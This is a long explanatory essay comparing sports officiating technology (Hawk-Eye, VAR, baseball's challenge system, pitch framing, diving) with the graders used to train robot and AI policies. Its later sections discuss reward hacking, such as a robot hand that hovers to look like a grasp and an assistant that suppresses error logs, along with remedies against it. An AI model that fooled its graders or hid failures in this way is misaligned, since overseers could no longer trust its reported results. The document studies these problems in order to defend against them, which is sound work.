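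Not everyone in tennis wanted to show Hawk-Eye's uncertainty. Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?* quotes Stuart Miller, then head of the ITF's technical centre, as saying in 2008, "I'm not sure that the role of Hawk-Eye is public education". There are practical reasons for his view: a match needs an answer, an error circle wouldn't make that answer more accurate, and random errors favour neither player in the long run. But cricket is open about the uncertainty, and the umpire's own judgment counts when the tracking result is uncertain.

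Hiding the error also makes mistakes harder to find. At a 2007 match in Dubai, Hawk-Eye called a ball in, but both players and the umpire thought it had landed out, and Nadal said its mark was still visible outside the line. The officials had to accept Hawk-Eye's call. The company behind Hawk-Eye argues that people tend to misjudge fast balls that touch the line and skid beyond it, so the players and umpire may have been wrong. An animation can't settle who was right, because it comes from the same measurements that the players were disputing.

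### The moment of the pass

Offside decisions in football need an accurate time as well as accurate positions, because what counts is where the players were when a teammate played the ball. A figure for position error alone would therefore understate the uncertainty. Any timing error turns into a position error:

position error = speed at which the players are separating × timing error

If an attacker sprints forward at 6 metres a second while a defender steps up at 4 metres a second, the gap between them changes at 10 metres a second. At 50 frames a second, that is 20 cm from one frame to the next.

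How much of this affects the decision depends on which frame the officials choose. If they always pick the frame nearest the kick, the error is at most 10 cm, averages 5 cm, and can favour either the attacker or the defender. If they always pick the first frame after the kick, the error averages 10 cm and always makes the attacker look too far forward, which is worse because the errors never cancel out.

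| Readings per second | Time between readings | Change in the gap | Largest error from the nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 ms | 40 cm | 20 cm |
| 50 | 20 ms | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 100 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 500 | 2 ms | 2 cm | 1 cm |

Faster cameras help, but the main difficulty is timing the kick. Players move smoothly enough for software to fill in their positions between frames. At 50 frames a second, a straight-line estimate is off by at most a quarter of a millimetre, even for a player accelerating at 5 metres per second squared. A kick is abrupt, so the frames on either side of it don't show exactly when it happened. A motion sensor inside the ball that takes 500 readings a second can time the kick to within 2 milliseconds, and the cameras can then supply the players' positions at that time.

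The sensor adds a source of error because its clock has to match the cameras' clocks. If it runs 5 milliseconds late, the measured gap between players separating at 10 metres per second is always off by 5 cm in the same direction. A kick also takes time, so the rules have to specify which instant counts. If the foot stays on the ball for 10 milliseconds, these players move another 10 cm apart during contact.

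The technology measured Erling Haaland as 3 cm onside in the Manchester derby described in the previous section. If an attacker and a defender are moving apart at 10 metres a second, the gap between them changes by 3 cm in 3 milliseconds. Slower players would leave more room for a timing error, so a margin in centimetres is hard to interpret without knowing the players' speed.

### The goal that seven cameras missed

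The figures so far are for systems that can see what they are measuring. On 17 June 2020, in the Premier League's first match after the pandemic suspension, Hawk-Eye's goal-line system lost sight of the ball.

The Premier League's *MW30 VAR review* describes an incident in Sheffield United's match at Aston Villa. In the 42nd minute, Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, fumbled the catch from Oliver Norwood's free kick and carried the ball over his own line. The goal-line system alerts the referee through a watch and an earpiece when the whole ball crosses, but the referee, Michael Oliver, received no signal and gave no goal. The match ended 0–0.

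RTÉ's *Hawk-Eye apologise for missing Sheffield United goal* reports that Hawk-Eye acknowledged the ball had crossed the line and apologised "unreservedly". Hawk-Eye said the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked all seven cameras around that goal. Guernsey Press' *Why were Blades' celebrations cut short by technology?* (2020) names the other Villa player as Keinan Davis. Hawk-Eye said it had never seen this level of occlusion in more than 9,000 matches. It also said the officials had tested the system before the match and that the system had "remained functional throughout".

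The system could fail even in working order because the referee's watch stayed silent both when the ball hadn't crossed the line and when the cameras couldn't find the ball. Oliver pointed to his watch to show that there was no goal, but the silence meant only that the system had not detected one. The automatic robot graders in RRM-Bench-1K have the same limitation, since none of them had a way to flag that a view showed too little.

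Video review should have caught the error but did not. Ordinary replays clearly showed the ball over the line, and the laws allowed the VAR to step in, according to Sky Sports' *Sheffield United ghost goal*. The refereeing body said the VAR had not done so because the officials on the pitch had received no signal and the situation was unique. Ostlere reports that VARs trusted the goal-line system implicitly and would not normally think of reviewing it. The video check therefore relied on the goal-line system being right. Sheffield United's manager, Chris Wilder, thought the VAR should have reviewed the incident, and Villa's manager, Dean Smith, admitted that his team "got away with one". The league had no plans to change its rules.

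In most matches, nobody holds the ball on the goal line behind a crowd of players, so one known failure in 9,000 matches doesn't show how often the system fails when that happens. That rate matters more, but Hawk-Eye's statement doesn't include the number of such moments. Nor would anyone on the pitch notice if the cameras lost a ball that stayed out, because the system is supposed to give no signal when there is no goal.

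### Why seven cameras were not seven chances

A simple calculation makes the Villa Park failure look almost impossible. Suppose something blocks each camera 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven lose the ball together is then

0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02%. This is already too optimistic for a system that triangulates, which needs two clear views. The chance that fewer than two of the seven cameras see the ball is 0.38%, about 17 times as high.

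The larger mistake is to treat the cameras' failures as independent. A goalkeeper who hugs the ball to his chest blocks many lines of sight at once. Suppose 5% of goal-line incidents are like this and each camera has a 90% chance of losing the ball in them. In the other 95%, the chance is about 27%, so each camera still loses the ball 30% of the time overall. The table compares the chance that every camera loses it at once.

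| Cameras | Blocked independently | With 5% crowded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.7% |

With seven cameras, total failure is now about 110 times as likely, although no single camera has got worse. Adding three more barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the crowded incidents. The 5% and 90% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Testing each camera separately wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the result would be 30% in both.

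All seven cameras at Villa Park were in the stands, so a body close to the ball could hide it from every one of them. A robot's hand closing around a small object can likewise hide it from all the cameras in a laboratory. A sensor inside the ball would have had other faults, but Nyland's arms would not have obstructed it.

### Errors by the people running the system

Tracking systems also depend on their operators. *Working with Electronic Line Calling*, a guide from the LTA, the governing body of British tennis, describes how live line calling is run. A review official calls foot faults from a screen, and an operator must select the correct service box and start the tracking before each serve. The guide acknowledges that this can lead to "operator error".

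At Wimbledon in 2025, the first Championships without line judges, operators mistakenly switched off line calling during a match, and a ball landed out without being called. As at Villa Park, people took the lack of a signal as a decision, because players assume a ball is in unless they hear a call. Better cameras could not have prevented this mistake, and the published error figures don't include it, because accuracy tests measure the system only while it is switched on.

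According to the LTA guide, live calling also leaves "no incorrect calls during the match", because the system announces every ball it judges to be out. That is true only if the system's verdict is correct by definition. Collins and Evans anticipated this shift from a decision aid to a decision-maker. In cricket, when the ball brushes the wicket, the batter is out only if one of the small wooden bails on top falls, and nobody calls the bails inaccurate. A sport can treat a tracking system the same way, but it then gives up a standard for finding the system's mistakes.

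### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball has made a similar choice. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge the umpire's ball or strike call, and Hawk-Eye's cameras then settle it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

The system measures the ball as it passes the middle of home plate, but under the traditional rule a pitch is a strike if it touches any part of a solid zone above the plate. A curving pitch could clip the front of that zone and still miss at the middle. Umpire Scorecards now judges umpires against the new zone, which its *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) treats as a formal redefinition of a strike.

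Redefining the strike zone can matter more than measurement error. Defector's *What Is A Strike* compares Bryce Harper's current strike zone with the one recorded for a pitch in 2022. The top is now about 7.6 mm higher, a difference nearly twice the system's median error. The system allows no margin for doubt on pitches near the edge, although the league allows one when it assesses its umpires. According to ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026), a dozen challenges in the opening days involved pitches within the stated margin of error.

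Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and overturned 5,686 calls. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% success rate overstates how often umpires are wrong. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts umpires' accuracy in 2025 at a record 92.83%.

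Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Viewpoint may be part of the reason. The catcher crouches directly behind the plate, and several teams have told their pitchers not to challenge because the catcher has a closer view of the pitch. But position can't explain everything, since results also vary among catchers. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, while Milwaukee's William Contreras, who challenged more than any other catcher, won 57%. Players can also improve at choosing when to challenge, or choose differently when more is at stake. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that batters did better in the playoffs than in the regular season.

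A challenge takes about 15 seconds, according to Front Office Sports (2026). That matches the median in the early VAR seasons for football reviews in which the referee relied on the VAR's information, and is about a quarter of the time for reviews at the monitor. Goal-line technology and live line calling are faster because they signal during play. These systems have a narrower task than a VAR judging a tackle, so the comparison doesn't show that a computer could review tackles as quickly.

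Newsday (2026) reports that games averaged five minutes longer in the first full month of the season. At the full-season rate, challenges would take only about 65 seconds per game. Walks, which a batter earns when the pitcher throws four balls outside the zone, rose 7.3% that month and probably account for some of the remaining time. Measuring the strike zone more strictly appears to have changed how people play.

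Most wrong calls probably still stand. If an umpire judges 150 pitches in a game as accurately as umpires did in 2025, about 11 calls would be wrong, but players overturn only 2.3 per game, or roughly a fifth. The cameras track every pitch, so the system has the measurements to correct nearly all the others, but it changes a call only if a player notices the mistake and has a challenge left.

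## Do players exploit what officials cannot see, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

Catchers cause some umpiring mistakes on purpose. In pitch framing, a catcher catches a pitch just outside the strike zone and moves the glove slightly so that the pitch looks like a strike. The rules allow this, and analysts can measure how well it works because cameras track every pitch.

### What pitch framing is worth

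Analysts score framing by comparing each call with what umpires usually do. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives an example in which a pitch clipped the edge of the zone but the umpire called it a ball. Umpires call a strike on 46% of pitches like that one, so the catcher's framing score was 0 − 0.46 = −0.46. A called strike would have earned 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. To get framing runs, analysts multiply each score by the runs the call was worth and add up the results over a season.

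Framing runs credit a catcher both for holding the glove still on a real strike, which helps the umpire see it correctly, and for dragging an outside pitch back over the plate, which makes it look closer to a strike than it was. A catcher can therefore earn framing runs without misleading anyone.

The catcher affects how umpires call close pitches. Called Third, an independent baseball site, looked at pitches from 2025 that landed within 1.5 inches of the strike zone's edge. Umpires called strikes on 51.7% of them for the most successful catcher and 33.0% for the least successful. Some of that gap is luck, because the measured rate for a catcher with only 200 such pitches, the minimum for inclusion, could easily be 3.5 percentage points above or below his true rate.

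Over a season, good framing saves a team several runs. Porat-Gibsh (2026) credits Austin Wells of the New York Yankees with saving 6.57 runs in 2026, the most among the main catchers of the 12 playoff teams, in *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* At the other extreme, Salvador Perez's framing had lost Kansas City 19 runs since 2022, about five a season, according to Kings of Kauffman's *How ABS could boost Salvador Perez's legacy and help the Royals*. About ten runs equal one win, so replacing Perez's framing with Wells's would gain a team roughly one win a year.

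Framing lost some of its value when players gained the right to challenge calls in 2026. TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) reports that the top 30 framers saved 0.704 runs per 100 innings in 2025 and 0.565 early in the 2026 season, a drop of about 20%. Over 1,000 innings, a catcher would save 5.7 runs instead of 7.0. Challenges may not be the only cause, because the new strike zone is also smaller. But luck has more effect on who makes the top 30 early in a season, which would make the drop look smaller than it is.

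Most wrongly called strikes still stand. In the opening weeks of 2026, umpires called 861 strikes on pitches outside the zone, and batters overturned 167 of them (19%), according to Verducci's *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB*. Detroit's manager, A.J. Hinch, told Verducci that he expects catchers to make smaller glove movements, and that framing now also influences whether the other team challenges. Catchers can therefore try to mislead the batter, whose challenges are meant to correct the umpire's mistakes.

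### Faking fouls

Football players can win a free kick or a penalty by falling as if an opponent had fouled them. Unlike framing, this is an offence, called simulation or diving, and the referee can show a yellow card for it.

*Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011) counted dives in 60 televised matches from six professional leagues. One observer used slow motion and several camera angles to classify each fall, and counted it as a dive if the player imitated the effects of a tackle after little or no contact. The observer found 169 dives, or 6% of falls. Referees awarded free kicks for about a third of the dives and punished none. A dive that looked like a foul from every camera angle would have counted as a tackle, so the real number could be higher.

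A simple inequality describes when diving pays:

q × V > r × C + S

Here q is the chance of fooling the referee, V is the value of the free kick or penalty, r is the chance of a booking, C is the harm a booking does to the player, and S is what the player gives up by not playing on. None of the 169 dives led to a booking, so r was evidently small. Players dived most often near the opponents' goal, where a successful dive is most valuable, although referees rewarded a smaller share of dives there.

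Leagues whose referees rewarded a larger share of dives also had more dives, and ranking the six leagues by either measure gives the same order. Players may have learned what their referees would reward. But players in some leagues may instead have been better at diving, which would also have led them to fool referees more often. The sample was also small, at ten matches per league.

The referee's distance from the fall also seemed to matter. In the middle of the pitch, where the referee was probably close, dives earned free kicks significantly less often than real tackles did. Farther away, there was no clear difference. David and colleagues used the area of the pitch to estimate how close the referee was, so they don't know where the referee stood for each fall.

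The evidence on whether VAR reduced diving is weak. SportsLens' *The Dark Art of Diving and VAR* reports about 25 bookings for diving per Premier League season in the 2010s, but only two in more than 200 matches from March 2020. Sports Illustrated's *Everton Players Responsible For Half Of All Yellow Cards For Diving* later counted 12 in one season. SportsLens suggests that players may be diving less, or that referees may be leaving doubtful cases to the VAR. Booking counts can't show which explanation is right, since the referees in the 2011 study missed or ignored every dive. VAR doesn't review ordinary free kicks, so a dive in midfield is about as safe as before.

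### Did players foul less after VAR arrived?

Fouls are easier to count than dives, but better surveillance can raise the count because officials notice more fouls, or lower it because players commit fewer.

American football shows how much an official's position can affect detection. Before the 2010 season, the National Football League changed where one official stood, to protect officials from injury. Calls for offensive holding, which means illegally restraining a defender, then rose by about 20%, according to *Identifying Changes In The Spatial Distribution Of Crime*. Kitchens, Makofske and Wang (2019), in *“Crime” on the Field*, found that adding an eighth official in a 2013 college football experiment also increased the number of penalties called.

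Fouls in Turkey's top football division fell from 31.8 to 26.2 per match after the video assistant referee (VAR) was introduced, while penalties rose from 0.32 to 0.42. These figures come from *Evaluating the Impact of Video Assistant Referee Implementation in Football* (Akdağ, Işın and colleagues, 2025), which compared 1,224 matches from the four seasons before VAR with 1,412 from the four seasons after it. Fouls kept falling under VAR, from 27.6 per match in the first season to 24.4 in the fourth, which Akdağ and colleagues interpret as players adapting over time.

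The study had no comparison league, so other changes could explain much of the decline. Under VAR, fouls fell by about 1.1 per match each season. If they had been falling at that rate since 2014, the trend alone would account for about three-quarters of the difference between the two periods.

*Season trends* (Clarke, 2022) reports that Premier League fouls fell from 28.7 per match in 2005/06 to 21.4 in 2019/20, the first season with VAR, and attributes recent declines partly to smarter defending. *Tactical review* (Clarke, 2019) reports that fouls fell while penalties rose in 2018/19, the season before VAR. A study without a comparison league might credit this same pattern to VAR.

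Trestcov (2022), in *Compliance Behavior Under Surveillance*, therefore compared Germany's top division, which introduced VAR in 2017/18, with its second division, which had not yet. Subtracting the second division's change from the top division's, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the two share.

Trestcov also tried to separate detection from deterrence. Referees in the top division initially gave 77 penalties in 2017/18. Video reviews cancelled nine of these, leaving 68, and added 25 that the referees had not given, so detection rose by 37% (25/68). To estimate deterrence, Trestcov used only the referees' original decisions. After 12 matches with VAR, players committed an estimated 32% fewer fouls that led to penalties.

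That estimate assumes that VAR didn't change how referees made their original decisions. A referee might leave a penalty for the VAR to catch, although the protocol forbids this. Trestcov checked whether referees with VAR experience behaved differently in the second division and found no clear change, but those matches had no VAR to rely on. Trestcov also noticed the 12-match delay in the same data used to test it, which makes a chance dip easier to mistake for an effect.

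Players from countries with VAR also committed fewer fouls in European competitions that didn't yet use it. They may have kept the habits they learned at home. But a change in their home leagues that had nothing to do with VAR would produce the same result.

English results differ. *When technology meets judgment* (Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues, 2026) compared the Premier League with the second-tier Championship, which had no VAR, in 2018/19 and 2023/24. Yellow cards, red cards and penalties all rose in the Premier League relative to the Championship. The estimated effect on penalties was 0.07 per match, but most of it came from a fall in the Championship, from 0.24 to 0.18. The Premier League's rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The published standard error of 0.0068 is also too small for such rare events. If penalties occur independently, it should be about 0.047, so the whole effect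 could be chance.

A study of 1,024 matches in Italy and Germany, summarised by Samuel and colleagues, found fewer fouls and yellow cards after VAR was introduced, but no significant change in penalties or red cards. Johansen and colleagues cite a Spanish study that found no significant changes. *The effect of monitoring and crowds on crime and law enforcement* (Humphreys, Marsella and Perez, 2022) analysed five European leagues separately and found that VAR's effect on fouls varied substantially among them. VAR may well deter some fouls, but results from one league do not reliably predict its effect in another.

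*The effect of the video assistant referee (VAR) on referees' decisions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found no clear change in fouls, penalties or cards between the 2015 Women's World Cup, which had no VAR, and the 2019 tournament, which did. With only 52 matches in each, the results are compatible with anything from a 15% fall in fouls to a 9% rise. *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024) found that matches with one VAR intervention averaged 13.5 fouls, the same as matches with none. This result is less relevant because players in both groups knew that a VAR was watching.

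### Where the comparison with AI holds

Athletes and AI policies both earn rewards from judges with a limited view. Pitch framing is the closest match because a catcher benefits from what the umpire believes and gets a lot of practice. If umpires judge 75 pitches per team in each game, a catcher who plays 100 games has 7,500 pitches judged in a season. By comparison, the drawer-opening policies described earlier had 5,040 practice attempts in each training run.

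Footballers get far less practice at diving than AI policies get at their tasks. The 169 dives in 60 matches come to about five per player over a 38-match season. Players also learn in training and from watching each other, but a developer can run many copies of a policy at once and use all their attempts to update the same network. That makes training much more likely to find a rare behaviour that fools the grader.

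A footballer who dives risks a booking and a bad reputation. A policy faces no such risk unless its developer builds a penalty into the reward, and even then the penalty has no effect if the grader can't recognise the fake. The difference may be smaller in practice, because referees rarely punish dives.

Sport can also reduce the benefit of faking without getting better at detecting it. *On-pitch concussion management* says that some players feign head injuries because the referee has to stop play. Since 2024/25, players who receive treatment have had to leave the field until the referee lets them return, which leaves their team a player short. The rule discourages faking, but it also disadvantages teams whose players are really hurt.

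Baseball catchers and soccer players who dive know which official they are trying to fool, and players can react to a new camera before being caught on it. Trestcov found that severe fouls fell as soon as video review (VAR) began. The 2017 robot hand would have changed its behavior only after footage from a second camera changed its rewards, though an AI system that can reason about its graders might respond more like the players.

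Sport has other protections that AI grading often lacks. Opponents complain, broadcasters film from many positions, and tracking systems can check pitches against an agreed definition of a strike. When a robot only appears to grasp a ball, no opponent protests, and the developer may have only the video that fooled the grader. An instruction such as "tidy the table" is also more open to interpretation than the definition of a strike.

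### Which officiating figures carry over

Findings about geometry carry over best from sport to AI, because an arm blocks a camera's view in the same way on a pitch and in a laboratory, but a tracking system's error in millimetres applies only to its own cameras and objects. A developer can use review times to roughly estimate labour costs. Batters overturned only a small share of wrong strikes, which is a reason not to rely on complaints to find errors, though the share depends on how many challenges the rules allow.

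Accuracy rates are much less useful. The 98.3% accuracy after VAR review in the largest study applies to incidents produced by footballers, not by a policy trained against VAR. Suppose a grader recognises every real success and every visible failure, but 2% of attempts are failures that look exactly like successes, so the grader is 98% accurate. If training then eliminates the visible failures, real and false successes keep the same ratio, as equally scored grasps did in the earlier example. The grader's accuracy after training therefore depends on how often the policy succeeded at the start.

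| Real successes before training | Grader's accuracy before | Grader's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 98% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% | 33% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish these cases.

Baseball umpires had their most accurate season on record in 2025, even after years of catchers trying to mislead them. But baseball grades its umpires, as Porat-Gibsh notes, and its tracking cameras show where each pitch went, so umpires can learn from their mistakes. A grader who has only the video that a policy has learned to exploit can't learn in the same way.

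## What reduces the risk, and what does each measure cost?

Developers of robots and computer-use agents rarely have anything like baseball's pitch tracking, so to get better evidence they have to add equipment, use more of people's time or discard some attempts.

In their survey of checkers for robot behaviour, Wan and colleagues find that credibility tends to fall as availability rises across the methods they reviewed. Availability covers how much a verdict costs, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often a developer can get one. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about the task. A person's verdict is slow and expensive, but it is based directly on what people wanted. A trained reward model can score every frame, but it may be wrong about anything unlike its training data. The easiest signals to obtain are ones the policy already computes, such as how familiar its current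 movements are, but these can give a failed attempt a high score if its movements look familiar.

Spending more on grading helps only if it provides information that the recording lacks. Paying a person to watch the 2017 robot hand from the front is expensive, and the person still misjudges it. A switch that closes when a drawer shuts is cheap and hard to fool, although it is useless for other tasks.

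### Depth cues and extra cameras

The cheapest remedy is to make the existing picture easier to interpret, as OpenAI did with its white lines. Markings at known positions help a grader judge distance by seeing which ones an object covers or touches. On a real table they cost little more than tape. But they don't help when the hand hides the point of contact, and the policy may come to depend on them if the markings are also visible to the robot's own camera.

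An automatic grader can receive a similar cue in numerical form. *AnyviewMeter* gives a reward model the camera's position and the direction of the line of sight through each patch of the picture. In a simulated cube-picking task, this reduced the error in the model's progress estimates by 14 to 27% without adding a camera. Seeing what an object hides still requires a second camera at a wide angle to the first.

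Each extra camera adds equipment and footage. A person who watches three views one after another needs three times as long, and an automatic grader needs some way to combine them. Averaging the scores can be less accurate than using the best camera alone. *AnyviewMeter* reports that, on cube-picking, the original Robometer's scores from the best of five cameras had a correlation of 0.79 with task progress. Averaging the scores from the best and worst cameras lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging all five lowered it to 0.50.

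The model can instead process all the pictures together before it gives a score. In a simulated stacking task, a cube on top of another can look much like a cube behind it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.14 with one camera, 0.15 with the average of two cameras' scores, and 0.05 with joint processing of both views. Across four simulated tasks, joint processing had 41 to 69% less error than averaging. On a real robot with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, it reduced the error from 0.103 to 0.081.

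Most of the improvement came from combining the pictures rather than from knowing the camera positions. For cube-picking viewed from far to the side, the error was 0.034 for the full version, 0.037 for a joint model without camera positions, and 0.101 for averaging. A developer with two good cameras might therefore do nearly as well without measuring their positions precisely.

The method needs a separately trained grader for each task. In simulation, each grader trained on 420 recorded attempts in under four hours on one graphics card. The evidence is limited because each comparison rests on a single training run. The real-robot recordings contain only successful demonstrations, labelled by elapsed time, so they don't test whether the grader would catch a robot that only appeared to stack a cup. No policy has yet been trained on the scores, and a hand close to the object could still block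 both cameras.

### Recording past the apparent end

Many false successes become visible a few seconds after the policy stops. The hand moves away and the ball is still on the table, a loosely held cup falls, or a server rejects a form. A developer can catch these by recording for longer, preferably with the robot's arm out of the way.

In their benchmark, Liang and colleagues scored each attempt both by adding up the actions the robot had completed and by what was still true at the time of scoring. The two final scores differed in more than a third of the attempts, which shows how much later events can matter. The share may be smaller in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately includes cases of lost progress.

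Recording for five extra seconds adds 17% to the length of a 30-second attempt. A policy can also adapt to a fixed delay. If it learns a grip that lasts six seconds, it will pass every five-second check. If the delay varies at random between 0 and 20 seconds, the same grip passes only 30% of the time, and the policy gets more reward by holding on for longer. Longer recordings don't help when the false success is stable, as when an object rests just behind the shelf where it belongs.

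### Letting graders answer "cannot tell"

A grader should be able to report that it can't see the decisive fact. None of the automatic graders in RRM-Bench-1K could do this. Liang and colleagues describe a few partial precedents. The model ProgressLM can label a question unanswerable, but it does so when a video doesn't match the reference demonstration, not when the camera misses the result. WARP-RM outputs probabilities for different amounts of progress, but nobody has tested whether its estimates become less certain when the camera shows less.

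Abstaining leaves some attempts ungraded, and the developer must decide what to do with them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and learns to hide 30 of its 40 failures. If the developer drops the ungraded attempts, the measured success rate rises from 60% to 60/70, or 86%. If the developer counts them as failures, real work done out of sight also loses credit, and training rewards the policy for making its work visible even when the task doesn't require it. Giving ungraded attempts a fixed score between success and failure doesn't always help, as the earlier example of the robot that occasionally drops the ball showed.

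Leaving a clip out of the training data doesn't stop the reward model from scoring similar clips later, so an abstention is most useful as a request for another view. Abstention also works only if graders notice that they are missing something, and those who approved of the robot hand didn't.

### Checking the final state

Sensors can supply facts that the video doesn't show. A switch can detect an open drawer, a scale can weigh poured water, and a force sensor can detect contact. On a computer, the grader can query a database or open a settings menu, which improved accuracy in the desktop tests described earlier. A simulator gives the exact position of every object and can re-render a scene to remove a known source of confusion.

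Wan and colleagues find that such checks are easy to repeat and offer the strongest guarantees of any kind of checker, provided that the rule and the measurements fit the task. That condition is hard to meet, partly because a switch on a drawer can't check a task involving a cup, so a robot with a hundred tasks may need a hundred checks. A force sensor in the fingers also registers contact with the table as readily as with the ball, and a policy could exploit that too.

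A check of the final state also does not cover how the robot got there. Wan and colleagues report that, in all the benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Having a person inspect the result avoids writing a rule for each task, but the labour grows with the number of attempts. At one minute per inspection, checking all 5,040 practice attempts in one of the drawer-opening runs would take 84 hours.

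### Choosing the view or questioning the system

A grader could watch just one camera's footage, choosing the camera after the attempt ends, when the policy can no longer react to the choice. Suppose four cameras film the robot, and a hovering hand scores 0.8 from one of them and zero from the others. If the grader picks a camera at random, hovering scores 0.2 on average, so it beats a real attempt only if real attempts succeed less than 20% of the time. Averaging all four scores creates the same incentive but takes four times as long. A grader who knows where to look can do better than a random choice, though football shows that a poorly chosen replay can also mislead.

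Lang and colleagues suggest letting the grader question the policy about facts that affect the grade, such as whether the fingers are touching the ball. This would take little effort if the answers were reliable. To ensure that they are, developers would have to find out how the policy represents the scene internally and translate that into terms people use. In 2024, Lang and colleagues wrote that a closely related problem, getting a model to reveal the information it holds, was unsolved.

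Training on graders' verdicts could also reward convincing answers instead of true ones. Lang and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case because they assume that what the grader sees depends only on what happened, not on the policy's description of it.

### Correcting for a known blind spot

If a developer knows what graders wrongly believe, the learning algorithm can take it into account. Lang and colleagues build the grader's belief about what lies behind each recording into reward learning as follows:

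1. Propose a reward for each state, and add the rewards up to get the value of every possible sequence of events.
2. For each recording, average those values using the grader's belief.
3. Use the averages in the choice formula to predict which recording the grader will prefer, and adjust the rewards until the predictions match the real choices.
4. Train the policy on the values of the events themselves, without the averaging.

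In the NumPy example, a quiet successful installation is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, a successful one with a long log is worth 4 more, and a visible failure is worth 1 less. If a grader thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning a quiet success and otherwise means a skipped installation, they rate the silent log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Ordinary learning gives stopping that full 4.5, so the assistant stops. The belief-aware method can work out what stopping is really worth from logs that aren't ambiguous. Logs without Python show how much a visible NumPy failure costs compared with doing nothing. Adding that cost back to the value of a log that shows Python followed by a NumPy failure gives the value of Python alone, which is 0 on this scale. The value x of a quiet success must then satisfy

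0.9 × x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

so x = 5. If half of all installations succeed, a quiet installation is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, a verbose one 1.5 and stopping 0. The algorithm therefore chooses the quiet installation, which is what the person wanted. This relies on the assumption that a failure costs the same with or without Python.

Lang and colleagues tested the method in four settings. A simulated grader supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible event sequences. Within each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

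| Setting | Ordinary learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% succeed; grader gives a hidden failure 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA, 10% succeed; grader gives a hidden failure 90% | Installs openly | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% succeed; grader gives a quiet success 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
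| NumPy, 50% succeed; grader gives a quiet success 10% | Uses the long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary learning found it in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the grader's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

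### Why some outcomes can't be valued separately

The robot hand shows what information was missing. Suppose that, from the only camera, a real grasp and a hovering hand always look the same. The grader thinks a grasp is 80% likely and rates the picture at 0.8, on a scale where a visible miss is 0. If g is the value of a grasp and h is the value of hovering, the grader's choices reveal only that

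0.8 × g + 0.2 × h = 0.8

The true values, g = 1 and h = 0, fit this equation, but g = 0.75 and h = 1 also fit it and would teach the robot to hover. More labels would measure the 0.8 on the right more precisely but would never provide a second equation.

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues makes this general. If G is the true value of each sequence of events, another function fits every choice exactly when it has the form

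G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ averages to zero under the grader's belief for every recording. G′ must also be something that a sum of rewards for individual states could produce. In the robot example, G′ takes 0.25 from grasping and adds 1 to hovering, and 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. The constant is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. G′ can change it, even if the algorithm knows the grader's belief exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

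In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The choices therefore fix only the average value of the two kinds of success. An algorithm can overvalue success with suppressed errors and undervalue success without suppression while keeping that average the same, and the policy then learns to suppress errors. In the NumPy example, the other logs supply the missing equation, which rules out this shift in value. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some value functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than ordinary learning does.

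Ratings of other outputs can remove the ambiguity left by a flaw the grader missed. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a grader rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Those ratings are compatible with a reward that favours security flaws. If the grader also rates a fifth piece and notices the security flaw in it, the algorithm can infer how much the grader dislikes such flaws and mark down the first flawed piece too, even though the grader still hasn't noticed its flaw.

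Similarly, graders who saw a hovering hand from the side would rate it zero, which would set h to 0 and therefore g to 1. But the reward model would also need more than the front camera's video to score the two events differently.

### The cost of knowing what graders believe

The belief-aware method requires the developer to know the grader's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values, as long as there was no ambiguity to begin with. How small the errors must be depends on the case. If the grader actually gives a quiet NumPy success a 90% chance and the developer assumes 80%, the estimate of its value rises from 5 to 5.6, and the algorithm still chooses the quiet installation. If the grader gives it 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the estimate falls to 2.5. A quiet installation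 then appears to be worth 0.75 and a verbose one 1.5, so the algorithm chooses the verbose installation, which produces a needlessly long log.

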